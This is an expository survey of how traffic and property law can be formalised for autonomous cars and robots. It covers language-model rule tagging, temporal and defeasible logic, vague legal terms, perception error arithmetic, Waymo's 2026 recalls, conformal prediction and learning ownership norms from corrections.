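| Retrieval of similar passages | 0.925 | 0.397 | 0.513 |
| Retrieval through a graph of linked passages | 0.866 | 0.037 | 0.070 |
| Jian and colleagues' own method | 0.953 | 0.763 | 0.804 |

(The F1 scores are apparently averages over many cases, so they don't follow exactly from the other two columns.)

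The paper's own method asks the model a yes-or-no question for every pair of provision and tag, namely whether the law describes a scene that includes that feature. For each tag, it adds a short learned prompt to the question. Training adjusts these prompts to make the answers correct and leaves the model unchanged. The method beats the best rival by 29.1 percentage points of F1. Much of the improvement seems to come from explaining each tag separately, because giving each tag its own plain-language definition already scored 0.764, while a single learned prompt shared by all tags scored only 0.260.

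The effects of the two kinds of error on a robot are not obvious. Suppose a provision has the tags $K$ and the scene in front of the car has the tags $Q$. The pipeline retrieves the provision only if $K \subseteq Q$, meaning the scene has all of the provision's tags.

Low precision means that $K$ contains tags that don't belong there, so the robot misses the provision in some situations where it applies. With plain prompting, the model often added "intersection" or "crosswalk" to provisions that only mentioned traffic lights. A car using those tags would fail to retrieve the rule at a traffic light on a straight road. Low recall means that tags are missing from $K$, so the robot applies the provision too widely. If a rule on reduced speed at roadworks loses its "work zone" tag, the car will slow down on every road.

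Applying an obligation or prohibition too widely is often safer than applying it too narrowly, but applying a permission too widely is dangerous. If a provision that lets cars use the hard shoulder in a special circumstance loses the tag for that circumstance, the robot will infer that it may always drive there. Even the best method in the table gets almost a quarter of its tags wrong on average, so a car relying on it would miss some laws.

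Jian and colleagues also tested the next step, where the model turns the retrieved provisions into instructions for the car. They reduced 5,897 recorded scenarios to 896 distinct combinations of tags and compared the model's instructions with ones people had derived. On a measure of word overlap, their method scored 0.733 for obligations and 0.772 for prohibitions, against 0.364 and 0.390 for the best competing methods. Word overlap is a rough test of legal accuracy, since an instruction with one wrong number would still score high.

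The scenarios in this test came with their features already described in a standard format, but a car on the road has to produce $Q$ from its own sensors. If it overlooks a feature, it will miss every provision that depends on that feature, without warning. For example, a car in Texas that mistakes a school bus for a truck won't find the provision that requires it to stop.

Matching by tags has another limitation, which better tagging would not fix. Adding a fact to $Q$ can add provisions but never remove one, whereas in law a new fact often cancels a duty, as the barrier between the roadways does in Texas. An engineer can work around this by tagging the provision "no barrier", but then the car must separately establish that there is no barrier. Exceptions are easier to handle in a formal language designed for them.

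### Temporal logic and the safe distance

Many traffic rules concern what happened before or what must happen next, but an ordinary logical formula describes a single moment. *Temporal logic* is a formal language for conditions that must hold at, before or until certain times. Its simplest common version can express that one thing must follow another, but not how soon. *Metric temporal logic* adds time intervals. For this reason, *TR2MTL* (2024) has language models translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic formulas.

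Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), translated rules for German motorways in four steps:

1. They collected the relevant rules from the German traffic regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and lawyers' advice.
2. They restated each rule in precise ordinary language, so that lawyers could check it. One paragraph of the German regulation covers both the distance between vehicles and needless braking, and it became two rules.
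3. They defined the building blocks, such as "is in front of" and "is in the same lane", in terms of positions and speeds.
4. They combined the blocks into formulas.

Their rule on following distance looks like this, with "ego" for the robot's car and "o" for any other vehicle:

$$G\big(\mathit{sameLane}(ego,o) \wedge \mathit{inFront}(o) \wedge \neg O_{[0,t_c]}(\mathit{cutIn}(o) \wedge P\,\neg \mathit{cutIn}(o)) \Rightarrow \mathit{safeDistance}(ego,o)\big)$$

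$G$ means "at all times", $O_{[0,t_c]}$ means "at some moment in the last $t_c$ seconds", and $P$ means "at the previous moment". The expression $\mathit{cutIn} \wedge P\,\neg\mathit{cutIn}$ is true only at the instant the other car starts to cut in, because it is cutting in now and was not a moment ago. The whole formula means the robot must always keep a safe distance from a vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle began to cut in within the last $t_c$ seconds. Maierhofer and colleagues set $t_c$ to 3 seconds. Without this exception, the robot would be in breach whenever another driver squeezed in front of it.

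The formula still needs a definition of "safe distance". The idea is that the rear car must be able to stop without a collision if the front car brakes hard. Let $v$ and $u$ be the speeds of the rear and front cars, $a$ and $b$ their braking rates, and $t$ the reaction time of the rear car. The rear car travels $vt$ before it starts to brake and another $v^2/(2a)$ while braking. The front car travels $u^2/(2b)$ before it stops. The gap has to cover the difference:

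$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} - \frac{u^2}{2b}$$

Take a rear car at 30 m/s (108 km/h), a front car at 25 m/s (90 km/h), a reaction time of 0.5 s, and braking rates of 8 m/s² for both. Then

$$d = 15 + 56.25 - 39.06 \approx 32.2 \text{ m}.$$

A gap of 29 m is too short, so the robot is breaking the rule. If its radar misreads the front car's speed as 27 m/s, the last term grows to 45.56 and the required distance falls to 25.7 m. The robot then classifies the same 29 m gap as lawful, even though the formula and arithmetic are correct. A smaller error would have the same effect, since any reading above 26 m/s, which is only 1 m/s too fast, makes the gap appear lawful.

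The verdict also depends on assumed values that no sensor measures, and the choice of these values can change the result more than the sensor error did. Maierhofer and colleagues assumed a reaction time of 0.3 s and braking rates of 10 m/s² for the robot's car and 10.5 m/s² for the others. With those values and the true speeds, the required distance is 24.2 m, so the 29 m gap is lawful after all.

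To test their formulas, Maierhofer and colleagues applied them to recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, each several seconds long and mostly from drone footage of German motorways. They found that 62.92% of the vehicles always kept a safe distance, 77.92% kept to the speed limits, and 36.56% obeyed all eight rules tested. No vehicle in the recordings reversed, stopped without cause or failed to form an emergency lane, so the perfect scores on those three rules show only that the formulas raised no false alarms.

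The low scores are harder to interpret. The recordings don't include a judge's verdict on each car, so a violation might mean that the driver broke the law or that the formula is stricter than the law. For the safe distance, it seems more likely that the driver broke the law, because the formula assumes fast reactions and hard braking and so requires only a short gap. Running formulas on real traffic also helps to find mistakes in them. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) reports that doing this with German rules for dual carriageways revealed errors in the building blocks of its own formulas.

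### Defeasible deontic logic and overtaking

A temporal logic formula has to include a rule's exceptions. The motorway rule against driving faster than the traffic to one's left has three exceptions, and adding a fourth would mean rewriting the formula. *Defeasible deontic logic* keeps exceptions separate. It combines obligations, prohibitions and permissions with defeasible rules, which other rules can override, and a ranking determines which rule applies when two conflict.

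A research team in Queensland, Australia, used this logic for the state's overtaking rules. Queenslanders drive on the left, so they normally overtake on the right. Some long vehicles carry a sign telling others not to overtake while they turn. Under rule 143(2), a driver must not pass such a vehicle on its right if it is turning right and signalling right, unless it is safe to do so. In simplified form:

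$$r_1:\ \mathit{sign} \wedge \mathit{turningRight} \wedge \mathit{signalRight} \Rightarrow [F]\,\mathit{passRight}$$

$$r_2:\ \mathit{sign} \wedge \mathit{turningRight} \wedge \mathit{signalRight} \wedge \mathit{safe} \Rightarrow [P]\,\mathit{passRight}$$

$$r_2 > r_1$$

$[F]$ marks a prohibition and $[P]$ a permission, and the last line ranks the second rule above the first. If the robot knows only about the sign, the turn and the signal, it concludes that passing is forbidden. If it then establishes that passing is safe, $r_2$ defeats $r_1$ and the prohibition no longer applies. In classical logic, by contrast, a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion.

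The Queensland team used a driving simulator to work through the example of a self-driving car trying to pass a long vehicle that is turning right. Five overtaking rules are relevant, and the team broke them down into 38 true-or-false statements. For each statement, they wrote queries to a database describing the car and its surroundings. At the moment they examined, the database did not show that the car had a clear view of approaching traffic, so the reasoner returned a prohibition. Adding that one fact would have changed the result to a permission.

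In this example, the robot was too cautious because it missed a fact that belonged to an exception. If it had instead missed the sign on the back of the long vehicle, the reasoner would not have applied the prohibition in $r_1$. Missing a fact can therefore be harmless or lead the robot to break the law, depending on whether the fact triggers an exception or the prohibition itself.

To compare the system with people, the team created 40 overtaking manoeuvres in eight traffic scenarios. Sixteen were clearly legal or clearly illegal, and the other 24 were close to the system's own thresholds. If the system required 10 m, for instance, a gap of 9 m or 11 m would be borderline. Eight driving instructors and 24 ordinary drivers watched videos of the manoeuvres, and ten people judged each one. They agreed with the system's verdict 84% of the time in the clear cases and 59% of the time in the borderline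 cases.

The researchers expected about 50% agreement on the borderline cases and took the result as a sign that those cases were ambiguous. They may be right, but a badly chosen threshold would also produce low agreement near it. The drivers' opinions are also only a stand-in for the law, since some drivers understood the traffic rules differently from others. The simulator supplied exact positions and speeds, and the system did not run in real time.

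### Open texture

Both translations had to replace words with numbers. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example of why this is hard, a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart held that a general word has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by cases where it is open whether the word applies. He later called this feature of law its *open texture*.

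Better perception doesn't help here, because a robot may identify the roller skates perfectly and still not know whether they are vehicles. A delivery robot at the park gate would first have to decide whether it is a vehicle itself. Lon Fuller, a critic of Hart, thought that even the core cases were less settled than they looked. He asked about residents who want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Everyone would call the truck a vehicle, but a court might well ask what the rule is for before ordering the truck's removal.

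Lawmakers have reasons to use such words. McLachlan and colleagues divide road law into two sets of rules. The rules for manufacturers, such as those on brake design, are precise and fairly easy to turn into code. The rules for drivers use terms like "due care and attention", which can cover unforeseen events and let courts weigh competing values. A car maker can meet every technical standard and still have no precise account of what the rules for drivers require. McLachlan and colleagues call this the "semantic normative gap".

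Maierhofer and colleagues argue instead that traffic rules are vague because courts must be able to decide cases with little evidence, and that a car that records everything around it can work with exact rules. Their explanation fits a rule on distance, which witnesses can only estimate. It fits "due care" less well, since a complete recording of a drive doesn't settle how much care was due.

In practice, engineers usually pick a number for a vague legal term. Maierhofer and colleagues define a vehicle as being in a traffic jam if at least three vehicles ahead of it in its lane are moving at no more than 10 km/h. The limit is 30 km/h for "slow-moving traffic" and 60 km/h for a "queue of vehicles". In such traffic, a car may pass vehicles in the lane to its left at a "slightly higher speed", defined as a difference of less than 20 km/h. These values are sensible, but a court might decide that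 two slow vehicles are enough for a traffic jam, even though they don't meet the program's definition.

It helps to keep the definitions of a rule's terms apart from the rule itself. *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, 2017) first writes the rule in abstract terms and then defines each term, such as "maintaining safe distance", separately. It uses Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that the concrete version matches the abstract one. If a court reinterprets a term, an engineer could in principle replace one definition and leave the rest alone. However, the proof can't show that the definition matches what the law means.

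Another method avoids choosing a single number for a vague term. The *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) report that a German group, which included a car maker, a law firm and a software company, formalised 111 traffic rules for motorways. To handle the vague terms, the group wrote each rule in two versions, one to detect with certainty that a car has obeyed the rule and the other to detect with certainty that it has broken it.

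In Hart's park, this would mean a narrow definition of "vehicle" that includes only things such as cars and trucks, and a broad one that includes everything with wheels. Bringing in a car breaks the rule under both definitions, and bringing in a book breaks it under neither. Roller skates fall under the broad definition only, so the program leaves them undecided. To be sure of obeying the law, a robot would treat the undecided cases as forbidden, while an inspector who wants to be sure before issuing a fine would treat them as allowed. The robot would then refuse some things that are legal, and if the two definitions are far apart, it may refuse so much that it is of little use.

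### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A speed limit seems to have no open texture. Speeding is also usually a strict liability offence. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* explains that this means a prosecutor doesn't have to prove what the driver knew or intended. To detect a violation, a program needs only the vehicle's speed and the limit.

Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested how simple it is to turn speed limits into code in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, which they presented at Stanford in 2013. They recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and gave the data, with the speed limits, to 52 programmers. Working alone, each wrote a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets. One group was told to enforce the letter of the law and another its intent. A third received a detailed specification that had been through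 legal review.

Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the programs issued different numbers of tickets even though they all had exact data. The totals ranged from no tickets to one ticket for every speed reading above the limit. The detailed specification reduced the differences but did not remove them.

Part of the variation came from tolerance, since a programmer who enforces the intent of the law may overlook a brief or slight excess. Another part came from whether each reading above the limit is a separate offence or an unbroken series of them counts as one. Traffic police rarely face this question, which is raised in a passage from the paper quoted on Slashdot. A car that reports its speed once a second and stays over the limit for ten minutes has committed either 600 offences or one. The speed limit does not settle which, because legislators had no reason to expect an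 officer who checks every second.

The experiment was about enforcement, and a robot driver has an easier task. A car that never exceeds the posted limit should get no ticket from any sound version of the program, however its author counts offences. The car can avoid disputed cases by staying well below the limit, as long as it doesn't drive so slowly that it impedes traffic, which is why Google's car was stopped in California. This approach doesn't work for a duty to take reasonable precautions, because there is no agreed threshold to stay clear of.

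The four researchers concluded that details which look purely technical can amount to legal decisions, and that someone with authority to make rules should make those decisions. They proposed a body to set standards for such programs and wanted the code to be open to inspection. After the experiment, they asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a back door for herself.

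## Recognising the objects, signals and people the law names

The 52 programmers received the car's speed as a number, but a robot has to use pixels and laser reflections to judge whether most legal conditions are met. The law seldom specifies how to recognise the things it names.

### What Dutch law expects a driver to recognise

Prakken found that the Dutch traffic regulations contain many concepts that are clear to people but that a car has to recognise or judge. They range from quantities that a sensor can measure to situations that a car cannot identify from any single object.

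| What the car must establish | Dutch examples | What this takes |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity | Whether it is following another vehicle "at a short distance", which rules out full-beam headlights; whether it can stop within the distance the driver can see to be clear | Measurement, and a number for any vague word |
| An object | A tram, tunnel, bicycle lane or roundabout; a red lamp or the word STOP shown from a police vehicle | Often a single good image |
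| A behaviour | A driver ahead has indicated a left turn; a person moves with difficulty | Watching for some seconds |
| A role or situation | An authorised official giving directions; a funeral procession; a traffic jam; an emergency that permits use of the hard shoulder | Several observations, and knowledge of what they mean together |

The order is only approximate, because even a measured distance can be hard to establish. Article 19 requires drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear. The rear car in the earlier following-distance example, travelling at 108 km/h, would need about 71 m to stop. If a bend cuts the view to 40 m, the car has to slow to about 78 km/h.

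The arithmetic is easy, but the car also has to distinguish road it has seen to be empty from road where it has detected nothing, such as the stretch hidden behind a parked truck. Engineers often have the car keep a map of its surroundings that marks each patch as free, occupied or unobserved. Only the free patches should count towards the distance in Article 19.

Dutch drivers must give way to people who move with difficulty. A wheelchair or a white cane is visible in a single image, but a slow, unsteady walk becomes apparent only after a few steps. A frail man standing still at the kerb may show no sign of difficulty until he is already in the road.

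The facts that are hardest to recognise tend to have the most legal force. In the Netherlands, signs take priority over general traffic rules, and the instructions of authorised officials take priority over both. A car that fails to recognise an officer will keep obeying a sign or rule that the officer has overridden.

When Prakken wrote in 2017, the only automation the law allowed on the road was adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and help with parking. He thought fully autonomous cars might join ordinary traffic "within the next decades". By November 2026 Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, had 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the company was providing more than half a million trips a week.

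Such cars now routinely recognise lanes, traffic lights and other vehicles. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco, who thinks an automated vehicle can identify everything on the roadway but often can't understand context. He slightly overstates what the cars can identify, since Waymo's have also missed plain signs, but most of the failures that made news in 2026 did involve roles and situations.

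### From pixels to a legal condition

Suppose an officer at a junction raises a hand to stop the car. The perception software first *detects* the officer by marking the region of the image or laser scan that contains an object. It then *classifies* the region by giving each possible label a score, such as 0.95 for "person" and 0.80 for "police officer". *Tracking* links the regions in successive images, so that the figure in one image and the figure half a second later count as the same person. The software needs this link to recognise a gesture, because a gesture is one person's movement over several images.

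Each conclusion comes with a *confidence score* between 0 and 1. The score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten conclusions scored 0.9 are true. A rule reasoner like those described so far needs a true or false input, so the software also has to set a threshold above which a conclusion counts as true.

A robot must combine the results of these steps to decide whether a legal condition is met. To conclude that "an officer is directing this car to stop", it must find at least that there is a person, that the person is an officer, that the gesture means stop, and that the gesture is meant for this car. An error in any of these findings can make the conclusion wrong.

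Such errors add up. The Texas duty to stop for a school bus depends on at least five facts, from the type of vehicle to what lies between the lanes. If the car gets each of them right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all five right with probability

$$0.99^5 \approx 0.951.$$

If a car's description of a scene contains five facts, and the car gets each one right 99% of the time, about one description in twenty contains a mistake, assuming the errors are independent. With twenty facts, the whole description is right only about 82% of the time. To get the whole five-fact description right 99% of the time, the car would have to get each fact right about 99.8% of the time.

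Even if the five errors aren't independent, the result still lies between 95% and 99%. It would be 99% if the errors always occurred together, for instance only in thick fog. It can't fall below 95%, because five 1% chances of error add up to at most 5%. Not every mistake leads to an offence. A car that mistakes a concrete barrier for a turn lane will stop for a bus that it could lawfully have passed.

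### Why most alarms for a rare condition are false

A detector's alarms are much less reliable when the legal condition it looks for seldom holds. Suppose an officer is directing traffic in 1 of every 1,000 scenes. The car's detector finds 99% of these officers and raises a false alarm in 1% of the scenes without one.

In 100,000 scenes, there are 100 with an officer, and the detector finds 99 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 scenes. The chance that an alarm is correct is therefore

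$$P(\text{officer} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{99}{99 + 999} \approx 0.09.$$

A car that stopped at every alarm would make ten needless stops for each real officer, and a needless stop in moving traffic is dangerous. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this problem. This detector is right in 99% of scenes, but a broken one that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.9% and would miss every officer.

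A second look helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first look's. Before any alarm, the odds of an officer are 1 to 999. Each independent alarm multiplies the odds by $0.99/0.01 = 99$. One alarm makes them 99 to 999, which is the 9% probability above. Two alarms in a row raise the probability to 91%, and three raise it to 99.9%.

Context helps in the same way by changing the starting odds. If the traffic lights at a junction have failed, an officer is much more likely to be there. Suppose officers direct traffic in one of every five such scenes. The odds that an officer is present are 1 to 4 before the detector has found anything, and a single alarm raises the probability to 96%.

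In practice, the errors in successive images are rarely independent. A detector that mistakes a road worker in a reflective jacket for a police officer will probably do so again a tenth of a second later, because it is processing almost the same picture. If a false alarm recurs in the next image 90% of the time, a second alarm multiplies the odds that the person is an officer by only $0.99/0.9 = 1.1$. This raises the probability from 9.0% to 9.8%, and further images of the same kind add similarly little.

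The car needs a second observation that is not prone to the same error as the first. It might move closer, view the person from another angle, or use another kind of sensor. For example, a camera may mistake a life-size photograph of an officer for a person, but a laser scanner can detect that the photograph is flat.

### Officers and vehicles hidden from view

Extra images also don't help when something blocks the view, which engineers call *occlusion*. On 8 May 2026 a Waymo car came to an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, which summarises the company's filing, reports that the car stopped at the line when an officer signalled it to. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to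 AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

The car had recognised the officer and obeyed the gesture, but it seems to have lost track of how long the order lasted. An order to stop holds until the officer lifts it, whether or not the driver can still see the officer. If the program's condition is "an officer is visibly signalling stop", it becomes false whenever a passing bus blocks the view. The condition should be "an officer has signalled stop and has not yet waved the car on", which the car can only evaluate if it remembers the signal.

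A car that remembers the officer's signal to stop could wait indefinitely for permission to go if the officer leaves while hidden from view. It therefore also needs a way to find out that the officer has gone.

An intersection can look clear when another vehicle is hidden. In Article 19, Dutch law distinguishes an intersection that looks clear from one that the driver has seen to be clear. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, reports that Waymo recalled its software over the handling of officers' signals and had completed the update by 6 November.

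Researchers have also tried to infer what the sensors missed. Manas and colleagues describe a method called knowledge-based entity prediction. It represents a driving scene as a graph of objects and their relations, then uses patterns in many such graphs to predict what kind of object is probably missing from the scene. On two real driving datasets, its first prediction was right 87% of the time.

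Such a guess can justify slowing down beside a row of parked cars. It is weaker evidence that a legal condition is met, because the method predicts what such scenes usually contain. The method would presumably do worst on things that rarely appear, such as a military column.

### Closed freeway lanes

Roadworks can change overnight which lanes a car may use. Driverless taxis rely on detailed maps their operators prepare in advance, and Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) explains that a sudden change to the road can make the map conflict with what the sensors detect. The car then has to recognise the change from displaced cones, temporary barriers and workers' gestures.

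In June 2026 Waymo recalled the software of 3,871 vehicles because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, describes six incidents in Phoenix in April in which cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. It also reports that on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

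In the Phoenix incidents, the cars failed to recognise a sign. The roadworks were already planned, so better information could also have kept the cars away. Waymo later changed its operations to identify planned roadwork zones.

The cause of the Bay Area incidents is less clear. Waymo's report attributes them to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Better perception would not help a car that had recognised the closure but given it too little priority.

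At least one of these scenes was obvious to a person. Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo in May when it drove through a construction zone and sped up. He described signs, lights and distant police to CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

The incidents also came in clusters, with five on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area, which is consistent with correlated errors across a fleet. The cars run much the same software, so an arrangement of cones that misleads one will probably mislead the next. Human drivers also make mistakes at closures, but several in a row are less likely to make the same one.

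The remedy made cars better at recognising construction zones and gave those zones a higher priority. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one, and it let remote staff give more help. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and every driverless vehicle had the new software by 29 June.

Rivers reports that Waymo's cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and in another three on 9 November. According to Infobae, those three came three days after Waymo restricted where its cars operated, to reduce their exposure to freeway closures.

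On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from every freeway in the state. In a statement quoted by CBS News, the DMV called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. It noted that the incidents had recurred despite the corrections after May. To return to the freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating conditions.

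Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in other states too. On 19 November, while still working on a fix, it filed a new recall of its whole fleet over closed lanes.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven autumn incidents. We can't calculate how often its cars misread a closure without also knowing how many closures they handled correctly. At half a million trips a week, Waymo provided almost three million trips in those forty days, but most of them probably never came near a closed freeway lane.

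### A police car across all lanes

One of the incidents behind the Californian ban involved no cones or signs. On 6 November, a Waymo on a San Francisco freeway tried to get past highway patrol cars that were conducting a "traffic break". In this manoeuvre, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it, so that others can remove debris or deal with an accident ahead. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too.

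The police car, flashing lights and open road in this scene are each common, but their combination is rare. Software trained to name objects could correctly report a police car changing lanes, but the rule reasoner would still have no input showing that overtaking was forbidden. To provide that input, the software has to interpret the weaving as an order to everyone behind not to overtake.

Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California and was confused by the first one. But an officer swerving about with lights on seemed unlikely to want anyone to pass, so Hogan slowed down and stayed behind. A reasonable guess about the manoeuvre's purpose was enough, even without knowing its name.

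Vision-language models, which take images and answer questions about them in words, might supply such guesses, because their designers don't have to list every situation in advance. Manas and colleagues describe a planner by Han and colleagues that combines vision with language processing. It interprets the scene, looks up the relevant traffic rules and removes every manoeuvre that would break them. If it detects a no-passing zone, for instance, it disables lane changes for overtaking. But traffic breaks are so rare that if a vision-language model wrongly reports one in 1% of ordinary scenes, nearly all its reports of traffic breaks will be wrong.

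Some temporary restrictions don't have to be visible. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces rules that let local emergency officials send manufacturers a temporary zone that driverless cars may not enter and must leave if already inside. A car can then compare its position with the zone's boundary, which is close to taking a measurement, instead of having to recognise a difficult situation. This works only if someone has reported the closure, and an officer who has just stepped into the road has had no time to do that.

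### Prediction sets and logical constraints

A confidence score carries no guarantee that it is accurate. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that replaces the single best label with a set of labels, and the set contains the true label at a rate that the engineer chooses, such as 95%. It works with any classifier:

1. Collect $n$ labelled scenes that the classifier has not trained on.
2. For each scene, compute $s_i = 1 - p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A high $s_i$ means that it was badly wrong.
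3. Sort these scores and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. Call it $q$. The permitted error rate $\alpha$ is 0.05 for a 95% guarantee.
4. In a new scene, return every label whose probability is at least $1 - q$.

With 999 scenes, $q$ is the 950th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.7. The set then includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. If the classifier assigns a person in the road probabilities of 0.50 for "road worker", 0.35 for "police officer" and 0.15 for "pedestrian", the set is {road worker, police officer}. A classifier that returned only its best guess would have reported a road worker, and the rule reasoner would not have received "police officer" as a possibility.

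The guarantee holds only if new scenes come from the same mix as the collected ones, and a car that moves to another city may encounter a different one. The guarantee is also an average over all scenes. If officers appear in 1 in 1,000 scenes, the sets could omit every officer and still contain the true label 99.9% of the time. An engineer can calibrate the method separately on scenes with officers, but collecting 999 of those from ordinary driving would take about a million scenes.

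Perception software also answers several questions about the same object, and the answers may conflict. One set might list an object as a pedestrian while another lists it as flashing its indicator. Manas and colleagues' method, Knowledge-Refined Prediction Sets, builds the sets for type, location and action one after another, using a graph of which combinations make sense to exclude the rest. In the best cases on two sets of road recordings, one of them from Waymo, it made the prediction sets 80% smaller and 30% more consistent with one another, and they still contained the true labels at the guaranteed rate. However, a consistent description can still be false, as "road worker, standing in the lane, waving" would be if the person were an officer.

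Other researchers build logical constraints into the training of the classifier. An attacker can make a neural network misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign by altering the image so slightly that people hardly notice. One method in the survey uses human knowledge of the shapes and colours of signs as rules, and penalises the network during training when its answers break them. On a standard collection of German traffic signs, networks trained this way withstood such attacks significantly better than ordinary ones and did about as well on unaltered images.

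Constraints can also help when labelled examples are scarce. Stoian and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, used them to improve a detector's average precision by up to 3.95% when only a fifth of the training data had labels. The gain is modest but useful for detecting things that cameras seldom record.

Compliance depends more on whether the verdict is right than on whether each label is. Manginas and colleagues test the neural network and the rules together by passing a range of possible values for each pixel through both and calculating the range of possible conclusions. If every conclusion gives the same verdict, no change to the image within the chosen limits can alter it. If the range includes different verdicts, the test is inconclusive, because the calculation overestimates how far the result can vary. An exact test would be NP-hard. The guarantee covers only small changes to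 an image, so it would not apply if a truck passed in front of an officer.

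## Inferring ownership, authority and intention

Even perfect sensors would not reveal some legal conditions to a robot. If a delivery robot picked up a parcel from a doorstep, a flawless recording would show every movement of the gripper, but not whether the robot was stealing the parcel, collecting it for its owner or accepting a gift. Under England's Theft Act 1968, a person commits theft by dishonestly appropriating property that belongs to somebody else, with the intention of permanently depriving them of it. A camera records only the taking, because ownership is an institutional fact, and dishonesty and intention are in the taker's mind. Under the Act, a taker who believes the owner would have consented, had they known, is not dishonest.

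A robot could look up who owns a car or a house in a public register. Mugs aren't registered, so a household robot has to work out who owns them from what people say and do.

### Learning ownership from corrections

Briggs told his imaginary robots who owned which tower. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, describe a system that learns who owns what and the norms that depend on ownership. They ran it on Baxter, a two-armed research robot.

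The system links each object to each person with a probability of ownership. An object's probabilities can add up to more than 1 because it may have several owners. The system also stores general norms, such as "do not throw away anything that somebody owns", and permissions for single objects, which allow for exceptions like a favourite pencil. If the robot calculates a 75% probability that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the norm against throwing away owned things applies with a strength of 0.75. The robot keeps the wallet if this number is above a threshold that the user sets. With a threshold of 0.8, it would throw the wallet away even though it calculated that Alexis probably owns it.

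A short correction can teach the robot a lot. If somebody stops it with "Don't, that's Casey's!", it can learn that the mug is Casey's, that it must not pick the mug up, and that Casey's ownership is the reason. Tan and colleagues turn such corrections into norms as follows:

1. If a person forbids an action on an object, and no existing rule covers the case, the system starts from the broadest possible rule, "never do this". It adds conditions, such as an owner or a colour, until the rule still covers the object but catches as few permitted cases as possible.
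2. If a person allows an action that a rule forbids, the system cuts an exception out of the rule, chosen so that it frees few objects that should stay protected.
3. If a person states a rule outright, the system narrows it where earlier examples conflict with it, because people leave out context. "Don't touch my stuff" may mean "while I'm using it".

The system can also reason backwards from a prohibition to an owner, using Bayes' rule:

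$$P(\text{owned} \mid \text{forbidden}) = \frac{P(\text{forbidden} \mid \text{owned})\, P(\text{owned})}{P(\text{forbidden})}$$

Suppose a robot thinks a soda can has a 30% chance of having an owner, and its only rule is against throwing away owned things. If somebody then forbids it to throw away the can, the can must have an owner, so the probability rises to 1. If the robot also has a rule against throwing away full cans, and this can has a 50% chance of being full, the prior probability that a rule protects the can is $1 - 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$. The prohibition then raises the probability of an owner only to $0.3/0.65 \approx 0.46$.

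This inference works only if the robot already has the right rules, but it is still learning them. An unexpected prohibition could mean that the object has an owner or that a rule is missing. Tan and colleagues had no principled way to decide between the two, so they used a rule of thumb. Their system looks for new rules only when more than 10% of people's instructions conflict with the rules it has.

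They tested the system in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks. Three people owned five each, and nobody owned the other five. The system had to learn three norms: not to throw away owned blocks, not to pick up one particular person's blocks, and not to collect red blocks. When it received the correct permissions for every block and knew the owners for certain, its rules predicted 99.5% of permissions correctly. With permissions for only a quarter of the blocks, they predicted 78.7% correctly, and 76.1% when the system was also unsure who owned what. Assuming that everything is allowed would be correct 58.3% of the time.

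After learning the owners of half the blocks, the system guessed the owners of the rest with about 90% accuracy, mainly from where the blocks lay and who had touched them recently. This was fairly easy because the simulation was more orderly than a shared kitchen. Each person's blocks lay close together, and owners handled their own blocks a hundred times as often as other people did.

In another test, the system had to throw away every block it was allowed to. It made about 6 mistakes over the 20 blocks and received a correction after each one, while a robot that knew no rules made 15 mistakes. The system learned quickly, but a robot that learns the law this way needs somebody nearby to stop it in time.

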